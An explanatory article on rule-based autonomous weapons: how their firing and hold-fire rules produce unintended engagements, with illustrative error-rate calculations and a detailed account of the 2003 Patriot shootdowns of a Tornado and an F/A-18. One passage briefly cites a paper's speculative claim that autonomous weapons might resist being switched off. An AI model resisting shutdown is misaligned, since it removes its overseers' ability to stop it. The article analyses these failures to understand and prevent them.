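# Rule-based autonomous weapons in situations their rules did not foresee

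## How rule-based weapons decide to fire and how they go wrong

A rule-based weapon selects or attacks targets by applying conditions that people wrote in advance. Landmines that explode under a certain weight are among the simplest. Ship-borne guns, torpedoes that home on the sound of a ship, and munitions that search for radar signals are more complex, and air defence batteries whose computers pick out incoming missiles by speed, height and course are more complex still. Armed forces want such weapons partly because some attacks leave a person no time to respond. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that defend bases or vehicles with systems that can engage targets on their own under human supervision.

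Rule-based weapons can work well in the situations their designers had in mind, but fixed rules cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, a weakness called brittleness. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the American think tank Center for a New American Security, attributes both reliability and brittleness to the fact that the machine does exactly what its programmers wrote, whether or not that is the right thing to do at the time. A person who notices something odd can set the instructions aside, but the software follows them unless somebody programmed an exception for that case.

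### From sensor reading to shot

A person using an ordinary gun or bomb chooses where and when to apply force. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, contrasts this with weapons for which people specify a kind of target and sensor readings determine where and when force is applied. The position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) concludes that if a weapon needs no further approval after activation, its user cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike.

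In an air defence system, for example, a radar sends out pulses and records the echoes, and an echo that is strong enough counts as a detection. Software joins successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed, altitude and heading. The software then classifies the object by comparing its track with stored conditions and attaching a label such as "cruise missile" or "aircraft". The engagement rule is the set of conditions under which the weapon fires or signals its crew to fire. Before any shot, the software also checks the hold-fire conditions, any one of which blocks firing even when the object satisfies the engagement rule.

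A common rule is to hold fire if an aircraft gives a valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder (the radio that sends the reply).

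The engagement rule differs from the similarly named rules of engagement, which are orders that set when forces may fire. People who receive these orders can ask what their commander meant. A new restriction in the orders does not change the machine's engagement rule until someone translates it into a condition that the sensors can check.

A little notation helps with the rest. Write x for the list of features that the sensors measure for one object, E for the region of values that the programmers chose, and H₁ to Hₖ for the hold-fire conditions. The weapon fires when

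x lies in E, and none of H₁, …, Hₖ is true.

A rule-based weapon can fail in two ways. The dangerous error is firing at something its operators did not mean to attack, because the object's sensor readings meet the firing conditions and no hold-fire condition applies. The opposite error is letting a real target through because its readings do not meet the firing conditions. Article 36 calls the set of readings that meet these conditions the "target profile" and treats it as always an approximation of what people intended. The weapon cannot distinguish intended targets from other objects that fit the profile, because it has only the sensor readings.

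### An invented example

Suppose a battery guards an air base against low-flying cruise missiles. Its rule is to fire at any object that is moving at 200 to 300 metres per second, below 500 metres in altitude, and heading within 10 degrees of the straight line to the base, unless the object sends a valid IFF reply. Five objects approach.

| Object | Speed (m/s) | Altitude (m) | Degrees off the line to the base | In E? | Valid IFF reply? | Result |
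|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 240 | 60 | 2 | Yes | No | Fires |
| Airliner | 240 | 10,000 | 4 | No | No | Holds |
| Friendly jet | 220 | 300 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Friendly jet with a damaged transponder | 220 | 300 | 3 | Yes | No | Fires |
| Cruise missile on an indirect course | 240 | 60 | 25 | No | No | Holds |

The battery gets three of the five right. It shoots down the damaged jet, which is coming home low, fast and straight, and it does not fire at the missile on the indirect course. It makes these two errors even though the radar measures both objects correctly and the software applies the thresholds as written.

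Moving the thresholds reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the designers lower the altitude limit to 100 metres, the weapon will not fire at the jet, but it will also not fire at a missile that climbs to 150 metres to clear a ridge. If they widen the heading limit to 30 degrees, the weapon will fire at the indirect missile, but more passing traffic will be at risk. Article 36 describes the same trade-off between a narrow profile, which misses targets whose readings do not quite fit, and a crude one, which needs stricter control over where and when people use the weapon.

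The risk of a mistake also depends on how many flights the weapon encounters. If one friendly flight in 10,000 returns in the condition of the damaged jet, the chance of at least one such return over 10,000 independent flights is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A rule can therefore pass a long series of trials and still fail in a war with many more flights.

The shot at the jet is an unintended engagement, a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The US Department of Defense directive governing these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage in this term. A related term, unnecessary lethal force, means force against the wrong target, against a person or object that is no longer a threat, or beyond what the threat requires. A sentry gun set to shoot at people in a forbidden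 zone may hit the enemy soldier its operators intended to target, but seconds after he has dropped his rifle to surrender. If x contains only body heat and movement, his surrender does not affect the gun's calculation.

### Where the error comes from

Sometimes the rule is too broad. Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that detonates under any weight above 10 kg. Enemy soldiers will set it off, but so will every other person, many animals and all vehicles. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg responds to fewer things, but a farmer's tractor will still set it off. Because the sensor measures only pressure, no threshold will distinguish the tractor from a troop carrier.

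In other cases E is reasonable and the fault lies in a hold-fire condition. The designers may have left out a condition they needed, or the condition may fail, as IFF did when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a hold-fire condition depends on a reply from the protected aircraft, a broken radio lets the shot go ahead.

False sensor data can fill E with objects that do not exist. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles in flight because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He relied on a judgement about how wars begin, which the satellites did not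 measure. Scharre says it is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The system could raise alarms but did not launch anything itself, so the case is evidence about false readings more than about automatic fire.

A rule that works in one setting can also fail in another. Article 36 imagines a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. It may work well where only enemy armour is moving. On a road with three military and twelve civilian vehicles, the same weapon, if it strikes the first engine it detects, will hit a civilian vehicle four times out of five, assuming each vehicle is equally likely to come first. Moyes concludes that a commander has to know everything that fits the weapon's target profile, intended or not, and that it would be wrong to test such a weapon on armoured vehicles alone and then tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles.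 Even a well-informed commander's knowledge may become outdated. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists among the causes of failure a change after launch in the environment or in the context for lethal force. An opponent who knows the rule may also exploit it.

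Two rules that each look sensible to a reviewer can cause a failure together. Suppose the battery in the example gives a new track number to any object that reappears after three seconds out of sight, so as not to confuse one aircraft with another, and files each IFF reply under the track number. A friendly jet replies, passes behind a hill and emerges with a new number and no reply on file. If the battery fires before it sends its next challenge, it destroys an aircraft it had already identified as friendly.

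A weapon can also malfunction, firing when its rule as designed called for no shot, because a relay sticks or a coding error makes the software depart from its specification. The remedy is better maintenance or better code, and redrawing E would not help. The US Department of Defense groups malfunctions, coding errors, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" together as causes of failure. That suits a policy meant to cover every bad outcome, but engineers deciding what to fix need to separate malfunctions from flawed rules, because a weapon can pass every hardware check and still have a rule that will kill the wrong people.

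### Complexity and human control

People call these machines automatic, automated or autonomous, but often disagree on what the words mean. Scharre orders the terms by complexity, though he concedes that no clear boundary separates them. Automatic devices, such as mines and mechanical thermostats, respond to a simple threshold. Automated systems follow more complex rules, and he puts many modern weapons in this group. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or adapt, while others use it for elaborate rule-based systems that pursue a goal.

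He separately distinguishes three types of control, based on whether a person can stop the machine. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. In supervised operation, it carries on unless a person halts it. In fully autonomous operation, no person can intervene in time. Complexity and control vary independently. For example, a mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, but it is fully autonomous in this sense once someone has armed it. Scharre and Horowitz add the task as a further dimension, noting that a mine and a toaster both run on simple switches with nobody in control. The American directive categorizes weapons slightly differently, counting supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones.

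These labels describe what a person can do in theory. Approval is a weak safeguard if the crew has only the machine's own classification to go on, and Scharre says the operator must have enough information for a real decision. Supervision depends on having time to intervene. Scharre compares it to having a steering wheel in a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, where an inattentive driver has "merely the illusion of control". UNIDIR is even more doubtful about human supervision as a safeguard, citing aerospace research in which greater machine autonomy sometimes increased users' workload and left them with a poorer grasp of what the system was doing.

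### Damage potential

A person in control may not prevent the first wrong shot, but may well prevent the tenth. Scharre's term for what is at stake is damage potential: the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops. It depends on the inherent hazard (the type of armament, the kind of target and the surroundings), the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition, the geographic reach and the time until correction. For a whole force, it also depends on how many identical weapons are in operation. He gives a list and no formula, but most of the factors fit into a rough one:

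damage potential ≈ N × d × min(M, r × t)

Here d is the harm from one shot, M the number of shots on board, r the rate of fire, t the time until correction, and N the number of identical weapons that fail together. Reach affects the harm by changing how many wrong objects the weapon can hit.

Suppose a battery carries eight missiles and fires one every four seconds at targets it has misclassified. If no one can intervene, it fires all eight. If a supervising crew needs 20 seconds to understand what is happening and shut the battery down, it fires five. If the crew must approve each shot and recognises the mistake after the first, the battery fires one. Ten batteries with the same fault, facing the same conditions and each taking 20 seconds to shut down, would fire 50 missiles in total.

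Much of Scharre's case depends on the multiplication by N. Identical weapons share the same software and therefore the same flaws, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might err less often than a person, but argues that the risk would still differ in kind because a single failure could be so much larger. His study cannot settle the central question of whether a lower error rate makes up for that. Its evidence comes from accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft, spacecraft and the Patriot system, not from measured failure rates of fully autonomous weapons, and he says designers often cannot predict the rate of such accidents in advance.

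### Learned classifiers and written rules

Designers can also have a computer work out E from examples. In machine learning, engineers give a statistical model many sensor readings, often with correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the labels well. The weapon then treats an object as a target when the model's score passes a threshold. This method is attractive because no one can write down thresholds that pick a tank out of a photograph, and UNIDIR expects fixed rules to be insufficient for much of what armed forces want from such machines.

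An E still exists, but nobody chose its boundary, and reading the model's internal numbers does not reveal where that boundary is. The errors can therefore be strange. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Ordinary ideas of resemblance do not help a person guess what else lies inside E.

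*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a further problem, called drift. A model learns from data gathered at one time and place, and it becomes less accurate as conditions change, for instance when an army changes its uniforms in the middle of a war. The paper uses invented scenarios to argue for regulation and reports no experiments. Some of its claims, such as weapons that resist being switched off, are speculative, but drift is not. Drift is another case of a sound rule applied in the wrong setting. Written rules can also go out of date, as a speed limit does when the enemy builds a faster missile, but with a written rule an engineer can look up the limit, see that it no longer fits, and change it.

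Designers can inspect and alter written rules, which is a real but limited advantage. UNIDIR observes that many people regard such code as a robust safeguard, but it doubts how far inspection can prevent hidden interactions. Twenty conditions, each either true or false, allow about a million combinations. Forty allow about a trillion, which is too many for anyone to test, even though a reviewer can read all forty conditions in an afternoon.

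Large programs also contain plain mistakes. Scharre quotes an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those lower rates, 20 million lines, roughly the size of the software in the F-35 fighter, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Some of them surface only under conditions that no tester tried. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, a fault that testing had not revealed shut down all their onboard computer systems as the aircraft crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost them.

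## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: two friendly aircraft shot down

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard. The US Army has used the Patriot air defence system since the 1980s. Each battery has a radar, a group of launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where a small crew watches tracks on screens. Several batteries answer to a battalion, which runs its own control centre.

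Hawley has more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system, much of it as a US Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless a supervising operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range rockets that follow a high arc to their target. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Both shootdowns therefore began with a false report of a missile.

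### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March local time, Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Before the flight, ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF system and found it working. On the way back, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. At about 18,000 feet, the pilot began descending towards the base.

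A Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As ZG710 descended, the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched, and the missile killed both airmen instantly. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, says that the sequence from classification to impact took three minutes and that the battery fired a single missile.

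The software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. ZG710 met the criteria only when it began to descend.

The ministry did not publish the thresholds, so this example uses invented numbers to show how a worldwide rule becomes so broad. Suppose one type of missile dives at 10 degrees and 300 metres per second, and another at 40 degrees and 900 metres per second. A rule that sets one range for each feature, with a small margin, might accept any dive of 5 to 45 degrees at 250 to 950 metres per second, including many combinations that match neither missile. A jet descending at 6 degrees and 260 metres per second meets this rule. If the enemy has only the faster missile, the designers can narrow the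 rule to 35 to 45 degrees and 850 to 950 metres per second. The narrower rule covers one twenty-eighth of the original area, and the jet is far outside it.

The British board made the same argument about the real criteria, concluding that they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". Tighter criteria could have missed a type of missile that Iraq might have acquired without its enemies knowing. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that the criteria were broad because the army sends Patriot units all over the world and the software has to recognise whatever missiles they might meet. Using one set of criteria in every theatre saves the army from revising them before each war, but it exposed crews in Kuwait to false alarms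 from criteria meant for missiles Iraq did not have.

A valid IFF reply would have blocked the shot. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of reply, encrypted (Mode 4) and unencrypted (Mode 1). The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but the crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Some such power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Investigators found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge, so it may have flown the whole mission without a working transponder. But a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault.

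The board listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor because their absence made the accident more likely. But the codes may not have helped much. If the power supply failed completely, the transponder could not have answered in either mode. The ministry's summary does not discuss that possibility.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as friendly, even without a working transponder. The Cove adds that the lead Tornado's transponder was working. A crew who knew that two aircraft were returning together, one of them answering challenges, would have had good reason to doubt the missile symbol.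 According to McCarthy's analysis, the battery relied on Mode 4, which failed, as its only source of identification.

The board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was operating without its normal connection to headquarters. The weapon did not fire by itself; the ministry says that the crew launched the missile. It is less clear which engagement mode the battery was in. Hawley writes that after this accident commanders arranged for Patriot to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that units were already using that mode, but the ministry describes a decision by the crew and does not name a mode.

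#### Orders, routes and the missing minute

The crew obeyed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and reached the same conclusion. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board accepted that the transponder had failed but listed seven other groups of contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the rules of engagement.

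The British board's longer list of causes is a better guide to prevention than the transponder fault alone, because repairing transponders would have left Patriot's rules unchanged. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, so other friendly aircraft were bound to go unidentified. Since Patriot's rules treated a missing reply as a sign of hostility, the system would sooner or later have mistaken another descending friendly aircraft for a threat.

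The board also judged the rules of engagement too weak to keep a crew from shooting at a misclassified friendly aircraft. The rules let the crew fire at an anti-radiation missile, but the crew relied on the classification software to identify one. Human orders and machine criteria therefore depended on the same classification, although they looked like separate safeguards on paper.

Planners had a chance to keep the aircraft out of danger. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the board said that its route might have been different if the planners who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which way they were likely to fire. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF system, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

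Waiting might also have saved them. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board thought that the software would probably have classified ZG710 differently if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. It met the criteria during only part of its descent and would soon have stopped meeting them. Designers can therefore require a track to meet the criteria for a certain period before the battery treats it as a target, but during a 20-second delay, an anti-radiation missile flying at an assumed 600 metres per second comes 12 kilometres closer. Patriot crews had learned to fire early, and nothing on this crew's screen showed that their target would soon change its path.

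After reviewing the findings, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that a control authority challenge every aircraft's IFF system after take-off and confirm the reply. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Neither measure would change Patriot's criteria. Because Patriot was an American weapon, the British board recommended sending its full report to the two American boards and having liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

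### An American jet fires on a Patriot battery

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot mistakenly fired on the battery. According to a Central Command statement reported by Fox News, the pilot used an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no American casualties. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who witnessed the strike, recalled in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database that everyone around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

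The Defense Science Board counts this as one of three fratricide incidents involving Patriot, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. The board says the American aircrew mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. It is uncertain whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says it had locked on in preparation for firing, while Central Command's statement mentions only the lock.

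Patriot radars also locked on to "more than a few" other allied aircrews, according to a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. The crews released chaff (material that confuses radar), manoeuvred hard and called radar control aircraft to get the Patriot crew to break the lock.

The F-16 pilot had very little information and not much time. A radar lock warns a pilot of attack but does not show whose radar it is. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a person in place of Patriot's software would have spared the Tornado, because people also act on a simple rule when they have one alarming signal and a few seconds.

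### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, while the control system stayed in automatic mode. Once someone returned a launcher to ready, the battery could engage again.

The arrangement combined two settings, with these results for a track that meets the engagement rule:

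| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers stayed on standby, the choice of mode made no visible difference, because the battery held its fire either way.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, Patriot batteries were protecting American ground forces moving north. According to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Dallas station CBS 11 that relies partly on unnamed sources, adds that the screens showed a launch point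 in Iraq and a predicted impact at one of the batteries. More than one battery was tracking the supposed missile, and the battalion's control centre confirmed the track.

The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the battalion centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare for a possible engagement, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the track already met the engagement rule, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

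The launcher fired two missiles. The PAC-3, one of the types in use, finds its target with its own seeker during the last part of the flight and destroys it by flying into it. Hawley explains that the missile's seeker found no ballistic missile where the track had predicted one, but did find White's aircraft. Navy officials told White's father that White saw the launches and tried to evade. According to the father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

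In the notation above, standby was a hold-fire condition. The track was already in E and no other hold-fire condition applied, so when the director cancelled standby, nothing was left to prevent a launch. In semi-automatic mode, the battery would still have needed an operator's approval to fire after the same order.

Commanders had a reason to avoid switching to semi-automatic mode. Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to control each step directly. Standby seemed to provide a human check while keeping the speed of automatic mode. But the order to prepare the launchers also gave them permission to fire, so an officer could not have them prepared while he examined the track. Once he gave the order, he could only try to abort missiles that were already in the air.

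The safeguard also depended on several people understanding two settings the same way. A clearer design would have separate controls for preparing launchers and for permitting them to fire, and would show anyone about to change a launcher's state whether the change will cause an immediate launch. Crews could then test the whole sequence by feeding the battery a simulated track and ordering the launchers brought to ready.

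#### Was there a false track?

The accounts disagree about what the radar detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and the command centre mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Riggs's sources also say that the missile symbol represented White's aircraft. Hawley's own earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), describes the aircraft as misclassified. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* gives some support to his later version. It reports that, according to the army's history of the campaign, interference between the many electronic systems on the battlefield could have contributed to the loss.

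The evidence may never show whether the radar misread a real aircraft or created a track out of interference. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board says of the fratricides in general that investigators often lacked enough data to establish the exact causes. If the radar misread an aircraft, engineers need to improve the classification rule, but if it created a false track, they need to stop such tracks before they reach that rule. The standby arrangement was dangerous in both cases, because an order to make the launchers ready would have released missiles at either kind of track.

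Central Command's findings also show how agreement between batteries could mislead their operators, who became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile" after several reports. But two batteries with similar software, observing the same sky amid the same interference, do not provide independent evidence. Suppose each wrongly reports a missile in 1 per cent of cases. Both will do so in only 0.01 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 1 per cent if every error has a common cause, in which case the second report adds no evidence.

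Another battery came close to shooting down the second F/A-18. According to Riggs's sources, the aircraft changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. The officers there had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so they waited and examined the flight data. The next day, the battery that had fired at White saw fifteen supposed missiles at once and had lost contact with the battalion. It had authority to shoot, but its commanders held fire because they no longer trusted the screen.

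These stories come from anonymous soldiers, and no recordings confirm them, but they fit the British board's view that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Riggs says an operator could call up a track's speed by pressing one key, which would distinguish an aircraft from a much faster missile. On the night White died, the missiles launched before anyone had checked the speed. Checking might not have helped if interference had created a false track with the speed of a real missile.

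According to NBC News, Central Command concluded that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it did not explain how. Hawley says an army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging a rushed decision in hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

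The Air Force then imposed a much stricter restriction, under which Patriot units could not fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. They launched no more missiles during the campaign and so caused no more fratricides. Hawley notes that ballistic missile attacks often allow too little time to obtain permission and that, by luck, no more came. The weeks that followed therefore provide little evidence of how well the restriction would have balanced the risk of hitting friendly aircraft against the risk of failing to stop a missile.

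### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors provided enough evidence to count eight engagements as successes, and the board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The board acknowledged that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight, although their short range and the coalition's wish to intercept them at high altitude made the task harder.

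The perfect record covers only the missiles that Patriot engaged. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in the three weeks before the government fell. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The army gave no official explanation for the other nine, though the army's own history implied that at least three were on harmless courses. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low under power and can resemble aircraft on radar.

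During the same campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual missions, among about 60 Patriot fire units. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If each unit had observed each sortie once, the total would have been about 2.5 million. The true number depends on which routes passed near which batteries and how often each radar made a fresh classification.

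To see what numbers of this size do to a small error rate, assume for illustration that a battery wrongly treats a friendly aircraft as a missile once in a million observations, and that there are two million observations. The expected number of errors is

2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86 per cent.

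To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the designers would need an error rate of about one in 39 million. Tests can hardly demonstrate a rate that low. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent trials without an error, under conditions like those of the war.

Real errors are not independent. A transponder that fails at take-off may not work for the rest of the flight, so one aircraft can be at risk from battery after battery. Interference can affect several radars at once. For the same average number of errors, such clustering makes both a war without errors and several errors in quick succession more likely. The 86 per cent figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for Iraq.

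An error rate per observation still does not tell a crew how far to trust a missile symbol on the screen. For that they need to know how many real missiles there are compared with friendly aircraft. Suppose a rule flags 99 per cent of missiles and only 0.01 per cent of friendly sorties. The two rates are again illustrative, but the numbers of missiles and sorties come from the Defense Science Board:

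| Object | Number | Share flagged as missiles | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 9 | 99% | 8.91 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 0.01% | 4.10 |
| Total | 41,009 | | 13.01 |

About 32 per cent of the rule's flags (4.10 of 13.01) would be false alarms on friendly aircraft, even though the rule correctly ignores 9,999 in every 10,000 friendly sorties. To reduce that share to 5 per cent while still catching 99 per cent of the missiles, the rule could flag only about one friendly sortie in 87,000.

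If the enemy fired 900 missiles and everything else stayed the same, the rule would produce 891 correct flags and about four false ones, so less than half a per cent of the flags would be wrong. A crew could then fire at every flag with little danger to friendly aircraft from any one shot, and would have little time to do anything else. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, friendly sorties outnumbered engaged missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

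The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 and for protective measures such as safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for aircraft coming home. A battery can be set to hold fire on aircraft inside a corridor. Its radar measures their position directly, so this rule can protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The protection requires the aircrew to stay inside the corridor and the battery to have its current boundaries. An enemy who discovers the route can also try to use it.

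Hawley's earlier paper gives the figure that most alarmed the army, an 18 per cent fratricide rate. American units carried out 11 Patriot engagements, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. The rate is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The risk to an aircrew was much lower, because Patriot shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,500.

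Eleven engagements are also too few to establish a general rate. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, the 95 per cent confidence interval for two cases out of 11 would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent figure also combines two kinds of target. Ten engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those killed White. The other was the only American engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile in the war, and it destroyed the Tornado.

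## Why the Patriot errors were foreseen but not prevented

In 1992, eleven years before the two shootdowns, the psychologist John Hawley warned the US Army to expect trouble with Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley had worked on studies of the system since the late 1970s, and before that he had served as an air defence officer with older missiles. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s.

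Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable choice for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot's designers used the same approach for a system that works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to misread.

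Before the army fielded Patriot in 1984, some of its people wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating. But the studies Hawley worked on supported the view that the engagement logic was too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the army's first guidance told units not to use the mode. The mode remained in the system because it was available and because some Cold War emergencies might have called for it.

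Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a new, limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War its crews faced Iraqi Scuds, which left too little time for a person to direct each step, so they switched the system to automatic. Analysts later disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army came out of the war confident in the system. According to Hawley, it then reduced its crews' experience and training.

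Hawley wrote his 1992 paper while working at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the army's air defence school. The paper summarised the research on people and automation and applied it to air defence. He tried to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, but failed. After the war he gave the paper to the officer who had led the army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

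This account of the warning comes from Hawley himself, and the army's laboratory published a version of the paper only in 2005. He also says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a machine, but weak at predicting when or how often. Test results are better evidence that the army could have known about the problem. In his 2007 paper, Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that developers did not fully correct the problem and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) quotes Paul Scharre as saying that testers had already identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

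Hawley also reviewed about 20 years of the army's assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot. Most dealt with controls, displays and symbols, and none discussed whether a crew could still supervise the system effectively as it became more automatic. When a test did reveal a human problem, the usual response was to call it an isolated training matter to fix later, and mostly nobody fixed it. Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism.

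### Why watching an automatic weapon is hard

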